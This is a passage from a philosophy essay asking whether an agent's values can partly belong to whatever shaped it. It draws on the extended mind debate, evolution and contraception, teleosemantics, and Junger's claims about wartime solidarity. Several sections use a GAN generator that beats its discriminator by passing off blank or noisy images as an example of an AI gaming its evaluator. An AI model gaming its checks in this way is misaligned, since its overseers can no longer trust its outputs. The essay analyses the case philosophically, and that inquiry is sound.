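Constitution requires a different kind of argument, and Clark and Chalmers offer one. In Tetris, players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Clark and Chalmers cite research finding that a player takes about 300 milliseconds to choose a button and turn a shape on the screen, and about 1,000 to turn it in imagination. Players also turn shapes on the screen to find out whether they fit. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue for parity, meaning that a process in the world is part of someone's thinking if we would readily call it that if it happened in her head.

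Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere and does the same. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. They also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin in but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He goes to 51st Street, and they say he believed the museum was there. Unlike the surroundings in Putnam's example, which matter because of their history, Otto's notebook affects what he does now.

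Clark and Chalmers identify several features that make Otto a clear case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can consult it easily, and he automatically accepts what he finds in it. He also accepted the information earlier, although they are less sure that a belief requires this. They see no reason in principle why another person could not serve the same function as the notebook. A waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals, and they add that this might even be called extended desire.

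That last suggestion comes closest to a jointly held value. Many writers have an inner critic that objects to vague sentences, and we would normally count that critic as part of how they care about their work. If the editor raises the same objections, it can seem arbitrary to leave the editor out just because the objections come from outside the writer's head.

But a good writer disputes some of her editor's changes, whereas Otto doesn't argue with his notebook. This difference matters under Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* quotes a later statement of them, in which Clark says that a person should not usually subject the information to critical scrutiny, and gives other people's opinions as an example of what people do scrutinise. If the writer accepted every change without thinking, the editor would meet this condition better, but it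 would be less clear that she cared about good writing at all.

### Is coupling enough?

Adams and Aizawa think the whole approach rests on a mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. A thing can interact closely with a thinker without being part of her thinking. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle are coupled to it and make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. Showing that something belongs to a mind also requires knowing what kind of process it is. Adams and Aizawa propose that thinking involves non-derived content. The word "dog" is about dogs only because people use it that way, whereas a thought about dogs needs no such agreement. The ink in Otto's notebook, like the word, has only derived content.

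This condition would probably exclude the discriminator. Its output of 0.95 counts as an estimate that a picture is real because engineers designed it to be one and read it as one. The condition doesn't exclude the editor, whose thoughts are as genuine as the writer's. But when he judges that an ending is weak, the judgement is his, and we need a further reason to say it is also part of the writer's mind.

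Clark (2006) replied that Adams and Aizawa had misunderstood the role of coupling. They had joked that, on his view, a pencil thinks that two and two make four because a mathematician is using it. Clark answered that nobody supposes a single nerve cell thinks either. Coupling is meant to explain how something that can't think by itself becomes part of a system that can. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the extended mind against their charge. She says Adams and Aizawa accept that minds could extend beyond the head and deny only that they do.

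The reply answers the charge of a simple fallacy but leaves open which couplings make a larger mind. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher agree that the main argument for the extended mind commits no such fallacy, but propose that thinking spreads across a coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it represents. A writer and an editor sometimes do this, as when they sign a correction together or withdraw an article that neither can still defend. In a GAN, training corrects the discriminator when it misclassifies a picture and the generator when its picture fails to pass as real, but no part of the process takes responsibility for the pictures on behalf of the pair.

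In *The Embedded and Extended Character Hypotheses*, Alfano and Skorburg offer a test that a GAN passes more easily. They apply the debate to character, and they separate embedded character, which depends on the surroundings, from extended character, which the surroundings partly make up. They tell the two apart by looking at feedback, and they treat one-sided or lopsided influence as support only for embedding. The Sun affects a plant's growth, for example, but the plant doesn't affect the Sun. Justin Bieber, who had over 52 million followers when they were writing, influenced what people discussed on Twitter, but Twitter as a whole influenced him much more. Their example of balanced influence is a parasite that destroys a fish's tongue and replaces it, so that the fish eats with the parasite and the parasite lives off the fish.

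They classify stereotype threat as embedding. In experiments by Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson, black students did worse on a test when the researchers described it as a measure of ability. Without that description, they matched white students with similar earlier scores. Psychologists have since argued over the size of such effects. In any case, a society's stereotypes strongly affect a student, while one student's result hardly changes the stereotypes.

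Alfano and Skorburg use friendship as their example of extension. Ashley and Azim see each other several times a week, and each cares whether the other thinks well of them. When Azim is deciding what to do, he imagines how Ashley would react, and he revises this imagined Ashley whenever the real one surprises him. She does the same with him. If he starts to behave badly, she objects, and more strongly if he continues. Alfano and Skorburg conclude that each friend's good character partly consists in the other.

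A small model shows what balance adds. Let *w* be the care that the writer takes and *e* the standard that the editor demands, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose that after each article they both move a quarter of the way towards each other:

new *w* = *w* + ¼(*e* − *w*)  
new *e* = *e* + ¼(*w* − *e*)

Suppose a writer starts at 4, her editor starts at 8, and each repeatedly moves a quarter of the way toward the other. They go to 5 and 7, then to 5.5 and 6.5, and eventually converge on 6. Nobody could have predicted 6 by studying only one of them. If the editor never gives way, she moves to 5, then 5.75, and eventually converges on his 8. By Alfano and Skorburg's test, only the editor who compromises could be part of her character. The editor who never compromises remains part of her environment, even though he does her writing more good.

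Balanced feedback between two people probably isn't enough to make one part of the other's character. Two stars of similar mass orbit each other, and an astronomer can't predict the path of either without the other. They form a system, but neither star is part of the other. Balanced feedback is a good reason to study Ashley and Azim as a pair, but the claim that Azim's kindness is partly located in Ashley needs further argument. Alfano and Skorburg themselves mention a more cautious alternative, which is that Azim's kindness only depends heavily on his surroundings. The philosopher Robert Rupert argues that we should prefer this kind of explanation if it accounts for the same facts, because it requires less revision of what we already believe about minds. Whether or not Ashley is part of Azim's character, her objections explain why he behaves well.

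### When the writer learns to play the editor

Now suppose the writer notices that her editor loves articles that open with a childhood memory, and that he stops checking sources when he agrees with an article. She starts opening with childhood memories and writing what he already believes. He accepts her articles on the first try, but they get worse.

Dependence explains the decline, because the pressure that kept her careful has gone, but it doesn't settle whether she has failed by her own standard or found an easier way to get what she always wanted. Individuation does settle it. If she was trying to write good articles, as she and the practice understand them, she is now failing, and each acceptance delays her noticing it. If she only ever wanted to see her name in print, she has succeeded, and only the editor and his readers have reason to complain.

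Constitution has trouble with this case, although it gives the editor the largest role. If his verdicts make up part of the writer's value, then her value changed when they did. Twin Otto believed that the museum was on 51st Street because that was the address in his notebook. By the same reasoning, a writer whose editor now accepts flattery would value flattering articles, at least in part, and she is producing exactly those. Twin Otto discovers his mistake when he reaches 51st Street and finds no museum. The writer can be mistaken in a similar way only if her value is about something other than the editor's verdicts, and individuation provides that.

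A defender could answer that the editor holds part of her value only while he is working well. That restriction is sensible, but it requires a definition of working well. An editor works well when he can tell good articles from bad ones, so the standard again comes from the practice and not from him.

Another difficulty is that once the writer starts to manipulate the editor, she stops trusting his approval and studies how to get it. He is then no longer like Otto's notebook. Their influence on each other has also become lopsided, so he fails Alfano and Skorburg's test too. These accounts might explain how a jointly held value can end, and that could be a real loss. But a value that has ended can't be the standard by which her later articles fail.

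In the opposite case, the writer has an excellent article in an unfamiliar form and knows that the editor will reject it out of habit. She adds a childhood memory to get it past him, and readers admire the article for years. She has manipulated him, and he may reasonably resent it, but she hasn't betrayed her concern for good writing. She would have if his honest verdict were part of what she valued. Instead, she treated his approval as fallible evidence, much as an evidentialist treats a reward signal.

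### What the generator would need

A defender of the joint view therefore needs only individuation to say that the generator has failed when it gets a blank image past the discriminator. If the generator's value was about pictures like the photographs, the blank image falls short of it, even if the discriminator never held any part of that value. This version is less strange than the one Tyre described because it doesn't require a mind spread over two networks. It also lets us say that the discriminator itself has gone wrong.

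The arguments support individuation much better for the writer than for the generator. Something has to make the generator's value about good pictures rather than pictures that pass. Its training can't easily do this, because it rewarded good pictures only for passing and so fits both descriptions. The engineer's intention would favour good pictures, but then the generator has only failed the engineer, as a blunt knife fails its user.

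Showing that an agent's surroundings partly constitute a value would not settle what that value is either. An evenly matched generative adversarial network (GAN) is a very clear case of balanced feedback, since each of its two networks keeps changing what counts as success for the other. Even if we grant that the pair holds a value together, the value could be about resembling photographs or about winning a game, and the feedback is the same on both descriptions. When the generator pulls ahead, the feedback is no longer balanced, and we lose the reason for thinking that the two networks held anything jointly.

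The writer's past is just as ambiguous as the generator's, since for years the editor accepted only her good articles. But her attitudes can show which description fits her. She might reread an article after he has accepted it and wince at a claim she never checked. If she learned that he had started approving her drafts without reading them, she might look for another editor. A writer who cared only about his approval would have no reason to do either.

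## Does the joint view make evolution's goals our own?

Natural selection shaped the writer long before her editor did. It is the reason she has an appetite for food, sex and other people's approval. If the editor's standard can become part of her value because he shaped her, natural selection's standard seems to have at least as good a claim. Tyre's worry about where to draw the line amounts to this argument:

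1. The discriminator's standard is part of the generator's value because the discriminator shaped the generator.
2. If shaping an agent is enough to make a standard part of its value in one case, it is enough in every case.
3. Natural selection shaped people, and its standard is reproductive success.
4. Reproductive success is therefore part of what people value.
5. A couple who use contraception reduce their reproductive success, so they betray part of their own value.

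The argument implies that the couple have lost something by their own standard, a claim that would baffle most couples. It doesn't imply that they should stop what they're doing, because they may have other values that matter more, such as giving enough time to the two children they already have.

Comparing the discriminator to circuits in the couple's brains, instead of to natural selection, doesn't solve the joint view's problem. The circuits that make sex pleasant are a closer match, since a discriminator gives each picture a number, whereas natural selection is only the process by which some organisms leave more descendants than others because of the traits they inherit. Contraception leaves those circuits satisfied, but on the joint view, the generator's value is good pictures, which the discriminator is there to detect, and not whatever the discriminator happens to pass. By the same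 reasoning, the obvious candidate for what the pleasure circuits are there to detect is a chance to reproduce.

### Taste buds and screwdrivers

In biology, fitness means reproductive success. An organism's inclusive fitness is roughly its success in passing on its genes, through its own offspring or relatives it helps. An adaptation is a feature that spread because it raised the fitness of the ancestors who had it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, explains in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* why an organism can have adaptations without trying to raise its fitness.

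His main example is taste. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them did better. Calories are now so plentiful in rich countries that they do harm, and bread lacks nutrients that leaves and nuts used to supply, but our tastes have not adjusted. Nobody deliberately trying to maximise fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* adds that if taste buds were trying to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. The distinction comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who point out that natural selection cannot adjust an individual's behaviour to suit a particular situation. It can only favour responses that worked for earlier generations.

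Yudkowsky separates four things that the word "purpose" runs together, using a screwdriver and a taste bud. The same distinctions apply to a generator:

| | Screwdriver | Taste bud | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A designer who imagined turning screws | Ancestors who liked sugar and had children | Many rounds of training against a discriminator |
| Shape | A handle and a blade | A sensor connected to circuits that reinforce eating | A network that turns random numbers into pictures |
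| Consequence | A turned screw or a cut hand | Enough calories or too many | Faces, or blank pictures that pass |
| Meaning | Whatever a user wants it for | Up to the person eating | Whatever the engineer wants it for |

The object itself has only the shape. The joint view, at least as Tyre states it, takes a standard from the cause and treats it as the agent's own.

Someone could consistently hold the joint view and keep Yudkowsky's distinction, which concerns how organisms produce their behaviour. She could say that people execute adaptations and that fitness is also part of what they value. But she would lose the most useful part of the distinction, its explanation of how the couple can use contraception without failing at anything they care about.

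### A coin machine in Panama

The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses a coin machine to argue that a device's errors depend on what people are using it for. An American company builds a device, which he calls a two-bitser, to accept US quarters in a drinks machine. It also accepts a good enough fake, and we would call that a mistake. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as US quarters, so when someone ships the device to Panama, it accepts them without any change to its workings.

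Dennett thinks that whether the device makes an error when it accepts a quarter-balboa depends on why it is in Panama. If the local Pepsi franchise chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, accepting the first one is correct, and a US quarter now counts as a fake. If the device reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though somebody may soon find a use for the device. This would be true even if its counter showed that it had already accepted more than a million US quarters.

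Suppose a generator has overpowered its discriminator and now produces coloured noise. The engineer considers it broken, but a wallpaper designer likes the noise and takes the generator over. By Dennett's reasoning, it is now working properly. The standard has changed with the user, and the discriminator that shaped the generator no longer matters. The example therefore counts against the view that shaping is enough to set the standard. It also gives us no reason to think that the generator itself has ever lost anything.

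Dennett applies the same reasoning to people. He imagines someone who wants to sleep in a capsule until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, and another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission. He suggests that people are like the robot and their genes are like the sleeper. He concludes that our thoughts get their meaning from natural selection, much as the robot's get theirs from its designer. Yet he also says that we can learn to ignore our genes' interests and settle on a highest good of our own. Someone can therefore trace all human purposes back to natural selection and still reject the conclusion about contraception. Natural selection would explain why the couple can have goals, but those goals could still differ from its standard.

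### What a frog is after

Dennett believes that when biology supports more than one interpretation of a function, there is no further fact about which is right. Many philosophers have hoped for a more definite answer. In their teleological theories of mental content, the meaning of a mental state depends on biological functions. They usually take a feature's function to be whatever it did for earlier organisms that caused natural selection to favour it.

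The standard example in theories of mental content is a frog that flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. These are usually flies, but the frog will also swallow a lead pellet tossed past it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) compares two accounts of what the signal in the frog's brain means. Ruth Millikan argues that it means food, because the system that uses the signal spread because it fed frogs. On her account, the frog makes an error when it snaps at the pellet. Karen Neander argues that the signal means something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system can respond to those features but not to nutrition. On her account, the frog is right about the pellet, though a frog can still be wrong, as when one with brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand. Another candidate is that the signal means a fly.

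All three meanings fit the same evolutionary history. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls the importance of this indeterminacy "hard to exaggerate", because it has helped to convince people that the whole project may fail. The male jewel beetle raises the same problem, since his ancestors did well by pursuing females and also by pursuing brown, shiny things.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, an objection to Millikan's theory, is closer to the case of contraception. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. Those kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or some red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that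 there are no snorf around. Pietroski thinks this is absurd, because the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would happily run towards a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf.

If Pietroski is right, a kimu that runs to the flag has found what it was looking for, even though it will probably die. One of Millikan's defenders replies that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. That would be true for an animal that knew about predators. But people also get up early to watch the sunrise, and we don't assume they are after something more useful.

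Philosophers who explain desires by their evolutionary history also have to say which of a desire's effects it is a desire for. A desire for food leads to movement, then eating, then the absorption of nutrients, and finally greater fitness, and natural selection favoured the desire because of the whole sequence. David Papineau proposes counting only the most immediate effect that biologists would treat as a single unit when they explain how the organism works. This is supposed to make eating, rather than fitness, the object of hunger, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics doubt it removes all the indeterminacy. Some such limit is worth having because every adaptation spread by raising fitness, so if fitness were the content of one desire, hunger, fear and lust would all be desires for the same thing.

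Contraception always frustrates sexual desire if the limit for that desire falls at conception, but never does if the limit falls at sex. A theory that gives selection history a central role can therefore still conclude that the couple's contraception doesn't frustrate their desire, but only by adding a rule for where the limit falls that doesn't come from that history.

### Can we tell by watching?

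It is hard to find out what agents value by observing their behaviour without considering their history. The same behaviour fits many different values, as with the man who always orders coffee but may prefer tea. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function, which scores what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's mistakes and biases. An observer can see the agent's policy, meaning what it does in each situation, and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

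For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. The proof takes one line, because we can simply choose a planner that produces this policy whatever the agent wants. If the couple had only one choice to make, all of these descriptions would fit:

| What the couple want | How they choose | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid pregnancy | Always pick the best option | Use contraception |
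| As many children as possible | Always pick the worst option | Use contraception |
| Nothing at all | By fixed habit | Use contraception |

Watching for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. More surprisingly, choosing the simplest description doesn't help either. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the woman sometimes forgets her pill. The sensible description is that she wants to avoid pregnancy but is a little forgetful, and the program has to specify how forgetful. A sillier description is that she wants to do exactly what she does, including forgetting the pill. Any program has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and the silly description needs almost nothing more. A reversed description, that she wants to get pregnant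 and nearly always chooses badly, is about as short as the sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible descriptions are longer, but they don't prove it, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a reasonable choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann say in passing that human goals are certainly not roughly the same as evolution's. This is very plausible, but their theorem implies that nobody could learn it from behaviour alone. The couple might want as many descendants as possible and be extremely bad at having them.

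The theorem is also a problem for the target view, because behaviour doesn't settle what an agent is optimising for. We are confident that the generator optimises for fooling the discriminator because we know how training adjusted it, which is a fact about its history. So people who hold the target view also rely on the generator's origins, but they describe them as training to pass, while defenders of the joint view describe them as training to make good pictures.

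### A standard from the life form

We can judge an agent by a standard outside it other than natural selection's. Philippa Foot, an Oxford philosopher who helped revive Aristotelian ethics, proposed one in *Natural Goodness* (2001). Deep roots are good in an oak because of how oaks live, and Foot thinks we can judge human character in a similar way. According to *Foot's Natural Goodness and the Good of Nature*, she calls this goodness "autonomous" because it depends directly on how an individual relates to the life form of its species.

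Critics reply that biologists already explain what roots are for in evolutionary terms. If Foot relies on that explanation, a good human being is one who is well equipped to reproduce, and jealousy or a talent for cheating strangers might be a virtue. If she doesn't, she has to explain where else the standard comes from.

Foot's defenders answer by drawing on Michael Thompson's work on how we describe living things. "Human beings have 32 teeth" is true even though many people have fewer, because it is part of a description of the kind of animal we are, not a statement about all or most people. On this account, the standard comes from a description of how a species characteristically lives, and we can give that description without knowing how the species evolved. Human beings characteristically act for reasons, as a couple do when they consider how many children they can look after and then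 act on their answer.

This reply keeps reproduction from becoming the only standard. But people have also characteristically fought wars and kept slaves, so someone has to decide which regularities belong in the description. It is hard to see how to do that without already having an idea of living well. Some critics also doubt that our everyday picture of living things will survive scientific scrutiny.

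Even if Foot is right, a standard can apply to someone who doesn't care about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes how her view of this problem changed. In 1959 she argued that everyone has reason to be just, much as everyone has reason to want sound limbs. By 1972 she was comparing morality to etiquette. A rude guest breaks the rules of etiquette whether or not he cares about them, but they give him no reason to behave unless he wants to be polite. Similarly, she wrote, a man who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". In *Natural Goodness* she changed her view again, treating practical reason as a faculty that can work well or badly, like sight.

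Her 1972 position is the most useful for the question of betrayal. On that position, we can fault the generator for making bad pictures without claiming that it failed at anything it was trying to do. Natural goodness gives us no standard for the generator, because it has no life form.

### Four places to draw the line

A defender of the joint view needs a rule for when an outside standard becomes part of an agent's own value. There are four obvious candidates: the standard helped select the agent; the agent and its partner mechanism are still adjusting to each other; the agent would repair the partner mechanism if it broke; or the agent would endorse the standard on reflection. The table shows whether each rule makes the outside standard part of the agent's value.

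| Rule | Generator that has won: good pictures | Beetle on a bottle: reproduction | Couple using contraception: reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection history | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Continuing mutual adjustment | No | No | No |
| Willingness to repair | No | No | Usually no |
| Reflective endorsement | No | No | Usually no |

Appealing to selection history leads to the conclusion that Tyre wanted to avoid. It also gives no clear answer for the generator, because training selected for pictures that passed, and for a long time those were also good pictures. Some philosophers count only recent selection, which explains why a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. Counting only recent selection wouldn't help the couple, because if a wish for a large family is partly heritable, natural selection still favours people who have it.

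Defining values by selection history also excludes too much. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses an imaginary creature that forms by coincidence when lightning strikes a swamp and is physically identical to a normal human. He has no ancestors and no history of selection, so by this rule he would have no values. But he would run from a fire, and if he had the couple's memories, he would ask whether the children were safe. The rule wrongly implies that he wouldn't care about the answer.

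Requiring continuing mutual adjustment rules out natural selection, at least for individuals. The couple can change their plans in a week, but natural selection does not adjust to them in return. The requirement has to apply to individuals rather than lineages, because a population and its environment do change each other over many generations. The evenly matched GAN meets the requirement, but only until the generator pulls ahead, which is when a defender of the joint view wants to say that the generator has betrayed its value.

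The rule also lets in partners that nobody would want. A gambler learns the habits of an online casino, while the casino's software learns his and adjusts its offers to keep him playing. Each continually influences the other, yet the gambler doesn't value the casino's profit. The rule can also exclude people who should count. A woman may try all her life to be as honest as her grandmother, who died when the woman was twelve. Her grandmother can no longer adjust to anything, but her standard matters more to the woman than that of anyone she works with.

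Asking whether the agent would repair the partner mechanism gives better results. The generator's training gives it no reason to restore a weak discriminator, since a better one would only reject more of its pictures. The beetle does nothing to make his responses more accurate. The couple went to a doctor to break the link between sex and conception, but if they later want a third child and have trouble conceiving, they may pay a great deal to restore it. The rule can therefore give different answers for the same couple at different times, which seems right because what they want has changed. Yudkowsky's attitude to chocolate is a milder example. He likes the taste but wishes chocolate were less harmful, and he would accept a change to either the chocolate or his biochemistry.

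People also repair things for the wrong reasons. If the software that approves the step-count bonus began rejecting everyone, the woman who drums her fingers would report the fault, but only because she wanted the money. A better test is whether she would report it if it began approving everyone. The writer passes a similar test if she looks for a new editor when hers starts accepting drafts he hasn't read.

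Even the improved test can give the wrong result. A cult member might report that nobody is checking his confessions any more because years of fear have taught him to. A writer who cares about good work might be too tired or too flattered to look for another editor, and so fail the test even though she minds that her articles have got worse.

Reflective endorsement deals with some of these cases. The cult member might reject the confessions if he spent a year away, and the tired writer would agree that she should find a stricter editor. The couple can know all about natural selection and still see no reason to adopt its standard. Someone else might believe, for religious reasons, that sex should always be open to conception. Contraception could betray his values, but the standard would come from his faith, not natural selection, even though the two happen to agree here.

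Learning that natural selection produced a value can even be a reason to doubt it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, describe a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave him a pill to make him believe it. The belief might still be true, but he no longer has a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection like the pill. If a taste for revenge spread because it helped our ancestors reproduce, that doesn't show that revenge is good. These arguments are very controversial, and a couple who love their children needn't love them less after reading about the evolution of parental care. But if the arguments have any force, an evolutionary origin is a reason to doubt a value, and the joint view is wrong to treat it as a source of authority.

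The philosopher Sharon Street responds to such arguments by holding that moral facts depend on what a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral attitudes. On her view, if we had evolved differently, our attitudes would have been different, and so would what is right. Natural selection would then have influenced where our reflection starts, but its standard would play no part in determining where we end up.

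Endorsement has its own weaknesses. A two-year-old can't reflect on his attachment to his mother, but he loses something he cares about when she leaves. Reflection can also go wrong in people capable of it, as it does for the scholar whose years of counting citations have shaped her judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers' proposals for this kind of reflection are all underdefined, and they cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

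### Is what remains still joint?

An outside standard becomes part of someone's value when she adopts it as her own, at least for agents that can care about something beyond a verdict in their favour. The best evidence that she has adopted it is that she would repair a partner mechanism that had started to favour her unfairly, and would stand by that decision on reflection. Some cases will be borderline, and small children need a less demanding test. The rule gives a principled reason to exclude natural selection's goals unless she adopts them. A betrayal must be a loss by the standard of the party concerned, and a process can shape someone without her adopting its standard.

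The rule would even admit natural selection's standard if someone chose to adopt it. A man might read about evolution, decide that leaving descendants is the point of his life, and donate sperm at every clinic that accepts him. If he found out that one clinic had been throwing away his donations while sending him thank-you letters, he would be furious, and he would have lost something by his own standard, whereas the couple would not have lost anything by theirs.

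This removes much of the view Tyre described. If the agent's own attitudes determine which outside standards count, the partner mechanism doesn't hold half of the value. A defender of the target view might say that nothing joint is left, and that we have only added a few items to the list of things the agent optimises for.

The joint view still differs from the target view in one way. Suppose the couple think that being good parents means never letting their children fail, and they pursue that goal very effectively. On the target view, it is hard to explain how they could be doing badly by their own standard. But if other people, including their children, help determine what good parenting is, the couple can be wrong about what their value requires, like the young historian with her footnotes. The view can still be called joint because what the couple value depends partly on other people,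 even though the valuing is theirs.

The generator never adopted any standard, so this version of the joint view has the same implication for it as the target view. When the discriminator accepts a blank picture from the generator, only the engineer loses anything.

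## Do people lose part of their values when hardship is removed?

Tyre's second example is harder to dismiss than the case of contraception, because the people in it may care about what they have lost. It comes from the journalist Sebastian Junger, who thinks people act mainly for their group when in danger and mainly for themselves when safe. If he is right, people wished for safety and plenty for thousands of years, then got them and lost a sense of belonging that the danger had sustained. Tyre says they had been "pulling against" their circumstances, and that some of their true values lay in that tension.

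Tyre felt something like this himself. He usually keeps some distance from the groups he belongs to, but very early in the COVID pandemic he felt like a node in a network, passing on whatever useful information he could find.

### The soldiers who missed the war

Junger spent time with a platoon of American soldiers in Afghanistan. He told Publishers Weekly (2016) that many of them didn't want to go home, and that many missed the war afterwards. He concluded that people are happier when they live close together and rely on each other, even in hardship. His book *Tribe* extends the idea to civilians, some of whom remember disasters more fondly than weddings. A 2018 interview on the podcast EconTalk describes his subject as the human need to be needed.

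Junger claims that danger makes people act for their group, and that they care about the resulting way of life enough to miss it. Researchers have mostly tested the first claim, which is about behaviour. The evidence for the second, which is about value, comes largely from people's memories, so it excludes those who died.

### Does danger make people cooperate?

The best evidence concerns war. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed data from 16 studies of people who had lived through wars in places such as Sierra Leone, Uganda and Nepal. The studies compared people who had experienced more violence with those who had experienced less. Exposure to violence raised scores by 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations on an index that combined activities such as joining groups, leading community work and sharing money in experimental games. If scores follow a bell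 curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

In one survey in Sierra Leone, 44% of respondents said a member of their household had died in the war. People from households that had directly experienced violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings.

The comparison might be misleading if attackers targeted leading families, who would have gone to more meetings anyway. Researchers adjusted for wealth, status and location where they could, but Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that this can't remove the problem entirely.

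Most of these studies also fit poorly with Junger's description of a switch that flips back when the danger passes. They measured people years after the fighting, and the effect showed no sign of fading. In Georgia and Sierra Leone, according to *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, war had a lasting effect mainly on people who had lived through it between the ages of about 7 and 20. That looks more like a formative experience than a switch. A small Israeli study fits Junger's claim better. During the 2006 war with Hezbollah, older people temporarily became more willing to reward cooperation and punish failures to cooperate. But the study had no comparison group, so something else that happened at the time could explain the change.

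Junger's main claim is about whole societies, but Bauer and colleagues say their data can't show how war affects a society as a whole. If danger drew everyone in a village together equally, a comparison between its more and less exposed members would show no difference.

The effect may not require war. Bauer and colleagues found a similar effect among victims of crime, and they mention studies of earthquakes and tsunamis with comparable results. In Burundi, drought also made people more altruistic towards their own group.

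### Where the cooperation stops

In *Sebastian Junger on the Importance of Finding Your Tribe* (2020), an extract from his book, Junger defines a community as the people you would both feed and defend. Defending them usually means protecting them from other people. In the experimental games that Bauer and colleagues reviewed, exposure to war raised generosity towards people's own group by about 0.25 standard deviations, while the estimate for outsiders was 0.04 and not statistically significant. Young footballers in Sierra Leone who had seen more violence gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents, and they received more yellow and red cards.

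Exposure to violence in Tajikistan's civil war reduced trust even between people from the same village, especially where the opposing sides lived close together. Yet people exposed to the violence also joined more local groups, perhaps because they could choose whom they met there.

Evidence from Northern Ireland is worse for Junger's view. *Cooperation and conflict* reports field experiments in which people could donate to a school on their own side or the other side of the sectarian divide. Those who felt least threatened by the other side had a 64% chance of donating to its school, compared with 20% for those who felt most threatened. How threatened people felt had no detectable relationship to donations to their own side's schools. These are correlations, but they link feeling threatened to hostility and not to greater solidarity.

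People favour their own group even without a war. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* found such favouritism in every country studied. But if danger strengthens loyalty by giving people an enemy, they might be glad to be rid of some of what they lose in peacetime.

### Are there fewer suicides in wartime?

Junger also appeals to mental health. According to the Washington Independent Review of Books, he reports that suicide and psychiatric disturbances fell immediately after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Wars and Suicides in Israel, 1948–2006* traces this idea to Enrico Morselli, an Italian physician who reported in 1879 that suicides fell during wars and revolutions. The sociologist Émile Durkheim later argued that great wars bind people together by directing them towards a single end.

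*Revisiting suicide rate during wartime* (Aida, 2020) tested this in Sri Lanka by comparing districts that the Tamil Tigers claimed for an independent state with the rest of the country. The table gives average yearly suicides per 100,000 people.

| Districts | Before the war (1955–1980) | During the war (2000–2009) | After the war (2010 and 2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 27.45 | 16.45 | 17.08 |
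| Other | 20.63 | 25.18 | 17.70 |

The rate fell by 11 in the contested districts and rose by about 4.5 elsewhere, a difference of about 15.5. After adjusting for other factors, Aida estimates that the war was associated with a fall of 43% to 52% in the contested districts. However, the wartime figures cover only the last decade of a war that began in 1983, and that decade includes a ceasefire. Aida also lacked district figures for unemployment, which matters because falling unemployment may explain why fewer Americans killed themselves during the Second World War.

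The last column bears most directly on what people lost when the danger ended. The rate hardly rose in the contested districts but fell sharply elsewhere, so a defender of Junger could say that the contested districts missed out on an improvement. Two years of post-war data can't settle whether that is right.

In Scotland, by contrast, Henderson, Stark and colleagues (2006), in *Changes in Scottish suicide rates during the Second World War*, found that the odds of suicide were about 8.5% higher in the war years than the decline that ran from 1931 to 1952 would predict. They were about 18% higher among men aged 15 to 34. Henderson and colleagues suspect that the strain of facing combat and easier access to guns contributed. *Suicides, suicide attempts and suicidal ideation among children and young people*, a review of research on war and suicide, lists a study that found suicide fell in England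 and Wales during the same war.

In Northern Ireland, yearly suicides rose from about 150 in the mid-1990s to more than 300 by 2010, after the peace agreement. *Can we expect an increased suicide rate due to Covid-19?* reports two explanations, the lasting trauma of the conflict and a loss of community connectedness. The rise alone is consistent with both.

Suicide is also hard to count in a war. A review of *Tribe* in The Psychologist gives the example of a weary soldier who needlessly exposes himself to fire and dies. Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of belonging, since the suicide rate also depends on jobs, guns and, in Sri Lanka, the availability of pesticides.

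### Three descriptions of the loss

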